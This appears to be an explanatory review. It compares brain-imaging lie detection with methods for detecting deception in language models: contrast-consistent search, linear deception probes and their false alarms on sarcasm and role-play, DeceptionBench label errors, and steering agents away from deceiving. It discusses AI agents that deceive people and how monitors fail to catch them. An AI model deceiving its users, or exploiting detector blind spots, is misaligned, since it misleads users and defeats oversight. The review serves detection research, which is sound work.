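One hypothetical brain region responds to mental effort. It is active during 80% of lies, 80% of honest answers that take effort and 20% of easy honest answers. If a third of the honest answers take effort, the region is active during 40% of honest answers overall. The table compares it with a second hypothetical region that responds almost only to lying.

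| Region | Active during lies | Active during honest answers | Chance of a lie if half of all answers are lies | Chance of a lie if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to effort | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% |
| Responds to lying | 80% | 5% | 94% | 46% |

In a laboratory task where half the answers are lies, activity in the first region raises the probability that an answer is a lie from 50% to 67%. Where lies are rare, nine out of ten answers it flagged as lies would be truthful, and even the selective region would flag more truthful answers than lies.

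The 40% also depends on which honest questions the researchers asked. If all of them had been difficult, the region would have been active during 80% of lies and 80% of honest answers, so its activity would have provided no evidence either way. The starting probability of a lie also depends on the task, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out. An accuracy figure from one experiment may therefore not apply to another experiment or outside the scanner.

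Poldrack estimated such rates from BrainMap, a database of brain-imaging results, to assess how strongly activity in Broca's area implies that a person is using language. Poldrack later wrote that base rates of activation had been hard to obtain until recently. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* extends this approach by training decoders across many studies at once. A decoder that has to distinguish lying from dozens of other activities can't succeed just by recognising effort.

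The same criticism applies to research on morality. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* critiques the theory that moral judgment combines an emotional process with a reasoned one. It argues that much of the brain evidence for this theory relies on reverse inference. The regions involved take part in many kinds of thought, so their activity during a moral dilemma is weak evidence about which process produced the judgment.

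### Patterns that generalise

A pattern across many voxels can be more selective than the average activity of a region. However, a classifier trained on Anna's stories might detect some feature of those stories rather than lying. Researchers should therefore test it on a different task, such as a card game, with people whose scans were not used in training. They should also check whether it responds to things that usually accompany lying, such as effort, guilt and selfishness. A measure has discriminant validity if it responds to its target but not to these related things.

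Brain responses to ordinary concepts can generalise in this way. Ryskina and colleagues presented each concept as a highlighted word in a sentence, as a word surrounded by related words, and as a labelled picture. They found three brain areas whose voxels responded consistently to a concept in all three formats. A concept of lying would have to generalise further, because lies have no shared appearance or vocabulary.

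The direction in the model has to meet the same standard. Researchers would calculate it from one set of stories and test it on other kinds of material, including honest mistakes and difficult honest answers. These tests are easier to run on a model than on people because a model can process thousands of variations in the time one volunteer spends in a scanner. The published probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined had problems with this kind of test.

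Researchers should choose the model's direction before they look at the brain data. If they search thousands of activations for the direction that best predicts a brain pattern for lying, they will find one even if it doesn't represent lying. Another group could then reasonably object that the match exists only because the brain data was used to choose the direction.

### Removing what general language features explain

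Researchers can test whether each statement's score along the model's deception direction predicts brain activity. It probably will, at least slightly, because sentences about deception differ from other sentences in vocabulary, emotion and predictability. Variance partitioning measures how much of the variation in brain activity the score explains beyond what these features explain.

The researchers compare the $R^2$ of one regression with general language features ($L$), another with the deception score ($D$), and a third with both:

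$$\text{unique}(D) = R^2_{L+D} - R^2_{L}, \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_{L} + R^2_{D} - R^2_{L+D}$$

The invented figures below, in percent of variance, compare an ordinary story with a set of matched stimuli:

| | Language features alone | Deception score alone | Both | Unique to deception | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Matched stimuli | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

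On its own, the deception score does better with the ordinary story than with the matched set. But language features could account for 1.7 of its 2 percentage points, perhaps because the story's liars whisper and make excuses, so the method can't determine whether the brain was responding to the deception or to the words. In the matched set, deception and wording hardly vary together, so they share little variance and the result is easier to interpret.

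In an ordinary regression, the deception score's unique contribution will be zero if the language features include all the model's activations from the same layer, because the score is a weighted sum of those activations. Researchers can instead use features defined without the model, such as sentence length, word meanings and emotion ratings. Or they can remove the deception direction from the activations and measure how much worse the predictions become.

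*Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance of Audio Models* (2025) uses the method to partition the variance in recordings from the surface of the brain between three speech models and six families of features, which range from the sound spectrum to grammar and meaning. None of these families concerns what a speaker believes or intends.

### Whether the model uses the direction

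A direction could pass all the earlier tests even if the model does not use it. In experiments by Galeone and colleagues, for example, the probe for invented names was perfect but useless for control. The last requirement is therefore an intervention. Adding the direction to the model's activations should make the model mislead people in new situations, and removing the direction should make it stop. Neither change should affect the model's arithmetic or its ability to explain someone else's lie. Directions for related properties, such as falsity or hostility, should have different effects when researchers add them at the same strength.

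Some brain-model studies intervene differently, by removing part of the model's activations and checking whether the similarity score falls. In a conference poster on concreteness (the difference between words like "table" and words like "justice"), Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) set out to find neurons in language models whose removal lowers the score. Like a single-concept test, the study starts from one concept and looks for it in both models and fMRI data. But a lower score shows only that those neurons carried information useful for predicting brain activity, not what the model does with that information.

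### Sparse features

Another approach is to break a successful whole-model prediction into parts. This is difficult with ordinary activations because models represent more features than they have activations, so the features overlap (called superposition). Zeng and Gallant (2025) explain in *Disentangling Superpositions* that different combinations of overlapping features can produce identical predictions, so the regression weights don't show which concept a voxel responds to.

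A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is a small network that converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original activations, $\hat{x}$, from that list. Its training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. The resulting features often include some that respond to a recognisable topic or type of word. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This is also reverse inference, because a feature that responds most strongly to lies might also respond to secrets, surprises and jokes.

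Zeng and Gallant used a similar method to turn the numbers representing each word into sparse "concept atoms". When people listened to stories during fMRI, the atoms predicted their brain activity as well as the original numbers did. The atoms also separated overlapping brain representations of time, space and number, which are abstract concepts but not social or moral ones.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, June 2026) came closer to testing for a social concept. It used recordings of eight people who heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers converted activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B into about 32,000 sparse features, averaged each feature over the sentence, and added surprisal, a measure of how little probability the model gave the words. For each voxel,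 a regression that sets most weights to zero then selected a few features. In the voxels used to validate the method, it selected 18 on average, and these predicted activity about as well as the model's 2,304 ordinary activations.

Lepori and colleagues then examined voxels that responded reliably to the sentences but whose responses could not be explained by difficulty or concreteness. Many remained unexplained, but 32 formed a group predicted by the same features. The main features responded to emotions and relationships, people's actions, and words such as "his" and "their". The researchers then searched another 1,490 voxels for the same profile across the group's ten features, without using location information.

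In five of the eight people, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) fell within the left temporoparietal junction, an area that other studies have linked to reasoning about what people believe. The researchers compared these with 86 voxels that the ten features also predicted well, but with weights in different directions. Only 20 of the 86 (23%) were in the same area.

This is good evidence that at least some listeners have a group of voxels that respond to people as a subject, but weaker evidence for a concept of belief. The researchers didn't give these volunteers a separate task to locate the brain areas they use for reasoning about beliefs, and don't claim to have found them. The examples that most activate one of the people features include a chef who resigned and a former presidential candidate. A feature like this could respond equally to sentences about a liar and an honest witness,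 and the study reports no feature for deception or moral judgment.

Predictions of activity in the language regions also relied mostly on general features. The regressions favoured the 128 most general features, which make up 0.4% of the total. One of the two features they selected most often tracks how many tokens a sentence contains. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this feature probably reflects rare words, which the model splits into more tokens. Lepori and colleagues note that general features may predict voxel activity well partly because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. If so, fMRI might miss a specific concept such as deception even when both the brain and the model represent it.

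A month earlier, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, applied sparse features to recordings of eight people who listened to 27 stories. They are the same team that compared English, Chinese and French listeners. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT2-XL into types, and two graduate students checked a sample. At layer 24, all the features together explained 9.2% of the variance in brain activity:

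| Type of feature | Explained alone | Unique contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| Grammar | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Prediction of the next word | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Word form | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the remainder was shared between types. The researchers also divided the meaning features into five groups and used earlier brain studies to predict where each would do best. One group covers social and mental content, including a feature that responds to verbs such as "believed", "wanted" and "decided". As predicted, this group did best in the inferior frontal and anterior temporal cortex, with correlations of about 0.12. Across all five groups, the researchers had predicted six of the seven statistically significant combinations of feature group and region.

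The social and mental group is relevant to AI safety, but it is too broad to test for any one concept. It combines beliefs with wishes and decisions, and a feature for "believed" may not distinguish a true belief from a false one. The features did outperform ratings of individual words for concreteness, emotion and social content (0.285 against 0.194), which suggests context matters.

The study's intervention is less convincing. When Guo and colleagues replaced the meaning features with their average values, the reported loss of explained variance was 0.14, which is more than the 0.092 the full model had explained. They call the result consistent with a causal role, not proof of one. They also say that a stronger test, which swaps activations between matched stimuli, isn't feasible with natural stories.

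Other studies compare brains and models by individual features. *Back to the Feature* used recordings from the surface of the brain while people listened to a story. Different regions and moments looked alike in a simple analysis of the model's activations, but sparse features distinguished two language regions from each other, and activity before a word from activity after it. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain and Language Models* (2026) sorts features into those that brains and models share and those specific to one. Language about family, the body and action tended to be specific to the brain, so a study that starts from a model's features would tend to miss this content.

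*SAEs-BrainMap* works in the opposite direction, using activity in the brain's visual pathway to select sparse features in vision models. Researchers could try the same for deception, but they would first need a brain pattern that had passed the earlier tests.

### A low-rank space

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (October 2026), Paris and Finn asked how much of a model's activations an encoding model needs. They used three datasets: nine patients with electrodes who listened to a 30-minute podcast, three patients with electrodes who watched the film *Cars 2*, and eight people who heard stories during fMRI. They tested five trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters and a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

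Their method is reduced-rank regression. It begins with a regression that predicts the recordings from all the activations $X$, using weights $W$. The researchers then find the $k$ patterns across electrodes or voxels that account for most of the variation in the predictions, written $V_k$. Multiplying the weights by these patterns gives $k$ directions among the model's activations:

$$\hat{Y} = XW, \qquad A_k = WV_k$$

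Finally, they keep only those directions, fit a new regression and test it on held-out data. They repeat this with larger values of $k$ until the score stops improving.

Between 1% and 3% of the original dimensions were enough to match the full model's predictions. For the podcast, the average was 20 directions. In two of the datasets, directions learned from other participants worked about as well for a new person, although the researchers still had to fit a regression for that person. Transfer between datasets was only partly successful.

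The researchers also tried keeping the directions along which the activations vary most, but needed hundreds of them to do as well. Keeping only each model's top 100 such directions, as some studies do, could therefore discard information that predicts brain activity.

Paris and Finn then checked which of 34 properties of the text and speech were easier to read from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of high-variance directions. In all three datasets, these included a word's position in its sentence and the model's uncertainty about the next word. The properties closest to social or moral concepts were the speaker's identity and how positive or emotionally intense a word is. None of the 34 properties concerns belief, intention or deception, so the study can't show whether the low-rank space includes them.

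One result shows that a label can be misleading. The volume of the speech was easier to read from the brain-predictive directions, even though the models had received only a written transcript. Some properties of the text must vary with volume, and the regression kept them because they helped predict how people respond to sound. A deception score could be readable from the same directions for a similar reason, for example if characters in a story lower their voices when they lie.

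Researchers could still use this method to test a deception direction $d$ that they had already validated on the model. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the share of the direction that lies within the brain-predictive space is

$$s = \frac{\lVert A^{\top}d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

For a model with 4,096 activations per token and a 20-dimensional space, a random direction's share would average about 0.5%. A much higher share would be worth investigating with matched stimuli, but a low one would mean little if the recordings came from stories in which hardly anyone lies.

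## Deception, belief and truth

Neuroscientists have scanned the brains of people telling lies since 2001, and AI researchers have searched language models' activations for signs of truth and deception since about 2022. Researchers could use a brain pattern specific to deception to check what their probes of these activations detect, but the brain studies have not isolated one. The best attempt so far produced a detector that is only slightly better than chance at telling a lie from a merely selfish choice.

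### Falsehood, error, lies and role-play

Suppose a prospective tenant asks a landlord whether a flat has damp, and it does. The landlord could give a false answer without deceiving her, or deceive her without saying anything false:

| Case | What the landlord says | False? | Contradicts what he believes? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "No", because he has never noticed it | Yes | No | No |
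| Lie | "No", although he has seen it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | "I repainted last month" | No | No | Yes |
| Double bluff | "Yes, it's dreadful", in a tone that makes it sound like a joke | No | No | Yes |
| Role-play | "There's no damp here", while rehearsing a line from a play | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector for falsehood would flag the honest error and the actor's line but miss both ways of deceiving with a true statement. A detector that compares the landlord's words with his beliefs would not flag the honest error, but it would still flag the actor's line and miss the misleading truths. Only intent, in the last column, separates deception from everything else, and it is the hardest of the three properties to observe. So even a perfect method for reading beliefs from a model's activations would not be a complete deception detector.

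### What fMRI studies of lying have found

In a typical experiment, volunteers answer some questions truthfully and lie on others, and researchers subtract the average scan for honest answers from the average for lies. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, report that several studies found more activity in frontal and parietal areas during lies. Researchers usually found no areas that were more active during honest answers. Most neuroscientists concluded that lying takes extra effort, perhaps to hold back the truth and come up with a believable alternative.

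Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, combined 45 fMRI studies. They used activation likelihood estimation, which starts from the coordinates where each study reported a peak of activity. The method blurs each peak into a small cloud of probability, because the exact location varies between people and laboratories. It then calculates, for every point in the brain, the chance that at least one experiment truly had a peak there:

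$$\text{ALE} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the probability from experiment $i$. If two experiments give 0.02 and 0.03, the result is about 0.049. Researchers compare these values with those expected if the peaks coincided only by chance.

The 977 peaks formed seven significant clusters. Two were in the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain that responds to pain and emotion, among other things. Two were in the supramarginal gyrus, towards the back on each side, and one was in the left superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the frontal lobe. The other two were also in the frontal lobe, one on each side. The abstract lists them in the medial frontal gyrus, but the results table lists them in the middle frontal gyrus, which fits their coordinates, at least four centimetres from the midline.

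These regions are not specific to lying. When Meier and colleagues looked them up in a database of other brain-imaging experiments, the right insula was most strongly associated with pain tasks and the left with reward. The superior frontal gyrus was most strongly associated with tapping a finger or pressing a button, which is how volunteers in most of these studies gave their answers. The supramarginal gyrus had no significant association with any other task, so they suggest that it has a key role in deception. This argument is weak because they also cite work linking the region to working memory and to reasoning about other people's minds.

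The 45 studies are also more varied than the phrase "deceptive versus honest" suggests. In some, people judged other people's lies. In one, they tested a logical rule, and "falsification" meant finding a case that would disprove it. From another, the meta-analysis used a comparison of lies and truths, pooled together, against staring at a fixation point. The reported total of 2,836 subjects seems to count many people several times, because the group sizes in the meta-analysis's list of studies add up to only about 1,000. The meta-analysis is still good evidence that certain regions tend to be more active during deception tasks, but it was not designed to show which part of the task makes them more active.

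Brain stimulation can provide some evidence about causes. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that Priori and colleagues slowed people's untruthful answers by stimulating the frontal lobe, and that Karim and colleagues made people better at lying by changing activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex. These results suggest that frontal areas contribute to lying. But the stimulation affects a whole patch of cortex, so it may have changed a general ability that lying depends on, such as self-control.

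In 2006, the companies No Lie MRI and Cephos began offering fMRI lie detection to the public, claiming up to 90% accuracy. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen judged that the research met neither the scientific nor the legal standards for criminal courts. Most results were averages over groups, but a court needs a result for one person. Ganis and colleagues had also shown that volunteers could fool an fMRI test after learning countermeasures designed for it.

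### Instructed and chosen lies

The experimenter told volunteers when to lie in 26 of the 45 studies that Meier and colleagues combined, and volunteers chose for themselves in ten. One study included both kinds of lie, and Meier and colleagues classified the remaining eight as neither.

A volunteer who lies on instruction is following a rule, like someone told to press the left button whenever the right one is correct. He deceives nobody and gains nothing. Dupont, Santangelo and colleagues (2023), in *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making*, list three features that experiments on instructed lying often lack: a free choice to lie, another person to deceive, and a reason to lie.

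Their own experiment was a card game with all three. An opponent picked one of two face-down cards, one of which won the opponent money while the other lost it. Only the volunteer saw the card, and he could report the result truthfully or reverse it. In some rounds his choice was anonymous, and in others the opponent might find out. The volunteers didn't know that the opponent was a computer program.

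People lied for their own gain less often when the opponent might find out. Brain scans of 22 volunteers showed more activity during freely chosen lies than during truths in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to monitor conflict and effort, and in the anterior insula and three other regions. These results overlap with the meta-analysis, particularly in the insula. The supramarginal gyrus was not among the regions they found, but Dupont and colleagues searched only areas that were more active during free choices than during instructed ones, so they could have missed it.

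Among 15 volunteers, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about manipulativeness had less activity in the left anterior cingulate when they lied for money at the risk of exposure, and more when they told a truth that cost them money. Dupont and colleagues suggest that this activity reflects the control people need when they act against their own moral code. The sample is very small, but if they are right, the same signal would accompany a lie in one person and an honest answer in another, and a detector based on effort would work worst on habitual liars.

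Letting participants choose whether to lie also introduces a confound that instructed lies avoid. When people lie to win money, every lie is also a selfish decision, so a detector that appears to detect lies might be detecting selfishness instead.

### A lie detector that also detected selfishness

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. They scanned 40 people and analysed data from 33, excluding seven who had made the same choice in more than 90% of rounds in at least one game.

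In each round, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing money with a partner. One might give her $10 and him $7, and the other the reverse. The partner would choose between them without seeing the amounts, relying only on her message. In the deception game, she told him either that option A would earn him more or that option B would. One message was true, and the other was a lie that favoured her.

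The control game had the same payoffs and the same two choices, but the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". She could still steer her partner towards the option that paid her more without making a false claim about his earnings. Lee and colleagues treat these messages as neither true nor false. This simplifies slightly, because a person can be insincere about a preference, but the partner couldn't have checked such a message against the payoffs.

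Volunteers recommended the selfish option in 54.6% of rounds when doing so required a lie, and in 61.9% of rounds in the control game, where it didn't. Volunteers who lied more were not reliably more selfish in the control game. The correlation was 0.28, which is not statistically significant with 33 people.

The researchers then trained a predictor, a weighted sum of activity across the whole brain. They trained it on 32 people playing the deception game, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. In the first test, the predictor received two scans from each person, one averaged over their lies and one over their honest messages. It told them apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). It did much worse on single rounds, where its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes, was 56.6%. This means a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly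 chosen honest message only about 57% of the time.

Next, the researchers tested the same predictor on scans from the control game. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 69.7% of people (23 of 33), with an AUC of 55.4% for single rounds. Neither figure differed significantly from its counterpart in the deception game, but the sample was too small to show that the predictor did equally well in both games. In a more direct third test, the researchers mixed lies from the deception game with selfish choices from the control game, and the predictor distinguished them no better than chance.

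If Lee and colleagues had stopped after the deception game, they would have had a brain-based lie detector that was 79% accurate on people it had never seen. Testing on new people did not reveal that the detector confused lying with selfishness, because the two went together in both the training and test data.

### Dual-goal tuning

Lee and colleagues next asked whether the scans contained a signal specific to deception, apart from the shared one. Their method, dual-goal tuning, aims for a predictor that can predict lies in the deception game but does no better than chance at predicting selfish choices in the control game.

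They began with the weights $b$ of the original predictor, one for each voxel. From the control game, they calculated a second list, $C_2$, which records how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices. They then subtracted from $b$ the part that points along $C_2$:

$$b' = b - \tau\,\frac{C_2 \cdot b}{C_2 \cdot C_2}\,C_2$$

The number $\tau$ sets how much to subtract. Suppose there are two voxels with original weights (3, 1), and selfish choices raise activity in both equally, so that $C_2$ is (1, 1). With $\tau$ at 1, the new weights are (1, −1). A selfish choice still raises activity in both voxels, but the two effects now cancel. The predictor now measures the difference between the voxels, so it can still detect a lie if lying affects one more than the other. The researchers chose $\tau$ so that selfishness would not affect the predictor's output in people outside the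 training set either.

| Test on single rounds | Original predictor | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against honest messages | AUC 56.6% | AUC 56.0% |
| Selfish against generous choices in the control game | AUC 55.4% | No relationship (correlation −0.007) |
| Lies against selfish choices without a lie | Chance | AUC 53.3% |

The correction removed almost all of the predictor's response to selfishness and reduced its accuracy very little. The last row is the most important because it shows that the corrected predictor could distinguish lies from selfish choices, which the original could not. A predictor that was too noisy to relate to anything would also be unrelated to selfishness, but it could not make this distinction.

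Lee and colleagues compared three simpler methods, and none of them passed that last test. The first deleted the voxels most related to selfishness, which also removes the response to lying when the same voxels carry both signals. The second added the control game to the training data and labeled all of its rounds as honest. This teaches the predictor to separate lies from everything else, but it can still score selfish choices higher than generous ones while classifying both as honest. The third statistically removed the variation in control-game choices, and it also lost accuracy.

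The researchers repeated the analysis for small spheres of 33 voxels across the brain. At the usual 0.05 significance threshold, 18% of the voxels that predicted lying also predicted selfishness, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The left occipital pole, part of the visual cortex, predicted lying well before the correction but not after it. The superior frontal gyrus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate still predicted lying after it. Both are plausible candidates, and the superior frontal gyrus was also among the seven clusters in the meta-analysis.

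But dual-goal tuning removes only what the control game shares with the deception game. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining signal could reflect evaluating whether a message is true or holding back an honest response, because only the deception game involved messages that could be true or false. The experiment also had no honest mistakes, role-play or lies told for the partner's benefit, each of which would need its own control.

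Human brain recordings don't yet provide a standard for validating a probe. An AUC of 53.3% is useful evidence that the scans may contain a signal specific to lying, but it is far too low for labeling individual statements.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers often don't know which statements a language model represents as true, and if the model encodes more about a subject than they know, they can't supply the right answers themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need those answers. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

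The researchers put each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Is Toronto in Canada?", this gives one text with the right answer and one with the wrong answer, and nobody has to label which is which. A simple probe converts the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss averaged over $n$ questions:

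$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\right)^2 + \min\left(p_i^+, p_i^-\right)^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so training pushes the probe away from 0.5.

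A probe could also reach a loss of zero by detecting the word "Yes" and giving every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues first normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the typical difference between the two words.

The probe classified answers more accurately than the models did when asked directly, and it stayed accurate when the models' own outputs became unreliable. However, researchers need outside information to determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer also reaches zero loss.

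There is a more serious problem with the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency condition. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let the probe give "Yes" a probability of 1 when there is an animal and 0 when there isn't, and do the reverse for "No":

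| Question | $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a fish? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Toronto in Canada? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both answers are wrong, but the loss is perfect. A linear probe can learn such a rule only if the right combination of question and answer is easy to read from the model's activations, so the proof doesn't mean that the method will always fail. But in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the method and others like it found a prominent feature other than knowledge. They concluded that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations.

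*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to the normalisation step. This step removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which is the most prominent feature of the pairs. The method then assumes that the next most prominent feature is knowledge, which may be wrong. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, to remove other unwanted differences too.

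Farquhar and colleagues expect that, whatever the method, it will remain difficult to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. Suppose a model is writing dialogue for a medieval doctor who believes that bad air causes plague. The doctor's beliefs are as consistent as the model's own, so a search for consistency can't tell them apart. The role-play row of the landlord example shows the same problem, which arises constantly in systems trained to write in other people's voices.

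Opinions about these tools have changed quickly. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* reported that newer work had "recently resolved" criticisms of two lie-detection methods, including contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues published their proof a few months later.

### Stress tests for deception probes

Most current deception probes use labelled examples instead. These probes work only if the model has some internal state that reliably accompanies deception. In the easiest case that Smith and colleagues describe, a single feature is active whenever the model deceives, either because it helps to produce the deception or as a side effect. In their harder case, the model is a huge table of responses copied from another model. It could mislead users with the same words as the original, but it would look up deceptive and honest answers in the same way. Real models fall somewhere between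 these extremes, so testing is needed to find out whether they have such a state.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Position*, where they argue that research on human-like failures of AI needs stronger evidence. They used two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one with simple facts that the model was told to complete honestly or deceptively, and the other with scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie.

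Gupta and colleagues then wrote material that resembled deception but deceived nobody. In one test, the model sarcastically described the Mona Lisa as completely unknown. In another, it played a game in which every answer had to be wrong, and claimed that the Eiffel Tower was a trellis for dancing vines. It also answered as a medieval peasant and as an alien visiting Earth, both with limited knowledge. Three more tests reused lies from the role-play scenes, such as a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The model had to recite the lie as an actor, paraphrase it or translate it into Spanish.

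Every example counted as honest, so any alarm was a false one:

| Test | Share of honest examples flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% with both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the instructed-facts probe |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% with both probes |

The false alarms on sarcasm and the guessing game suggest that the probes respond to false or exaggerated statements, whatever their purpose. But falsehood alone doesn't explain the results, because the probes flagged far more of the recitals than of the translations, even though both contained the same kind of lie. Perhaps the probes respond when the model speaks in a character's voice. The peasant example gives this some support, since only the probe trained on role-play gave the wrong result.

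The low rates are harder to interpret. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so this test may have contained fewer falsehoods than the others. The paraphrases included honest comments about the task, and the researchers averaged each probe's score over the whole response, so those comments could have diluted a high score for the lie itself.

Gupta and colleagues tested only two probes on one model, and they say that their results may not apply to other methods or training sets. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on examples separating truth from obedience passed all of their tests, and Kumar's probes became more robust with more varied training data. The problem may therefore lie mainly in the training examples, but the earlier failures of eight published probes suggest that the problem is common.

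The labels can be faulty too. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, and found that 27 omitted a fact the model needed to recognize the deception. In one, a client asks an associate to present the tax authorities with a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The donation never happened, but that fact appears only in the answer key, not in the prompt. A model that presents the certificate has made an honest error, but a probe trained on this example would be trained to classify it as deception.

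*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (October 2026) reports that the internal states of AI agents predict whether they will later deceive someone, well before they do so, and that changing these states makes the agents behave more honestly. The second result goes further than a probe that only reads activations, because it gives evidence about whether the agents use these states. But an intervention can also reduce deception by changing something that leads to it. For example, if an agent lies because it is under pressure to finish a task, weakening its representation of that pressure would also make it more honest.

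### The same fault in brains and models

Lee and colleagues' original predictor and the probes in these stress tests failed in the same way. Each was trained on examples in which deception always came with something else, which was selfishness in the brain experiment and falsehood or a character's voice in the model data. Each did well on new examples with the same combination and badly when researchers separated deception from the other feature.

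This makes it risky to validate one detector against the other. Suppose researchers gave people and a model the two money games and compared an uncorrected brain predictor with an uncorrected probe. If both detectors responded only to selfishness, their average scores could look like this:

| Choice | Is it a lie? | Brain predictor | Model probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, deception game | Yes | 1 | 1 |
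| Generous, deception game | No | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, control game | No | 1 | 1 |
| Generous, control game | No | 0 | 0 |

The two detectors agree perfectly, but neither detects lying. The third row shows this, but a study that used only the deception game wouldn't include that row. If the detectors had instead learned different confounds, they could disagree even if the brain and the model represented deception in the same way. Agreement between detectors is informative only after each has passed its own controls.

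Dual-goal tuning could work on AI models as well as brains, because it requires only a list of weights and a matched control task. Researchers could apply it to a probe by subtracting a direction such as the one that separates recited lies from recited truths. They would need to check that the corrected probe still detects real deception, since removing a direction can also remove part of the representation of deception.

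### Emerson's experiment

Emerson planned to test contrast-consistent search on people by repeating the experiment of Burns and colleagues with ultra-high-field fMRI, which uses a stronger magnet than an ordinary scanner to capture finer detail. Volunteers would evaluate statements and their negations, and the search would look for a direction in their brain activity that separates the statements they accept from those they reject.

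The researchers could separate belief from truth by asking the volunteers what they believe. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia should have a "true" pattern for that statement. If a direction marked the statement as false, it would be tracking something other than his beliefs. The researchers could then ask him to lie and see whether the direction still follows what he believes.

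| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The direction follows each person's beliefs, including mistaken ones, and continues to do so during lies | The method can find something belief-like in a system known to have beliefs |
| It follows beliefs during honest answers but not during lies | Lying changes or hides the pattern, so a detector developed on honest answers may fail when it matters |
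| It follows another feature, such as surprise or the answer "yes" | Farquhar and colleagues' criticism applies to brains as well |
| It fails, but a classifier trained on labelled answers succeeds | The recordings contain the information, and the search can't find it |
| Both fail | The scanner may have missed the pattern, so the result says little about the method |

The first result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the direction found in a language model is also a belief, because the method could find beliefs in a brain and a different consistent feature in a model. It also wouldn't distinguish a liar from an actor, who also says things he doesn't believe.

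Overfitting is another obstacle. With 200 pairs of statements, the researchers would have 400 patterns of brain activity and tens of thousands of voxels, so they could get a low loss on the training data even if the direction were meaningless. They would have to reduce the number of voxels or dimensions and test the direction on new statements. Even then, the direction might track surprise instead of disbelief, because false statements often surprise the reader and surprise might be more prominent in the scans. Including statements that are true but surprising would help to separate the two.

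Emerson said a second post would describe the design in detail. He does not appear to have published results from the experiment.

### People and models on the same lies

No published study appears to have compared people's brain activity with a model's activations on the same lies. The nearest work, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), compares how people and a language model reword statements. It found that the model's versions almost exclusively signalled truth to a deception classifier.

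Researchers could start with the anonymised scans that Lee and colleagues have made public. They could give a language model the same payoffs and messages, calculate a direction for lying from its activations in the deception game, and use the control game to remove selfishness from that direction.

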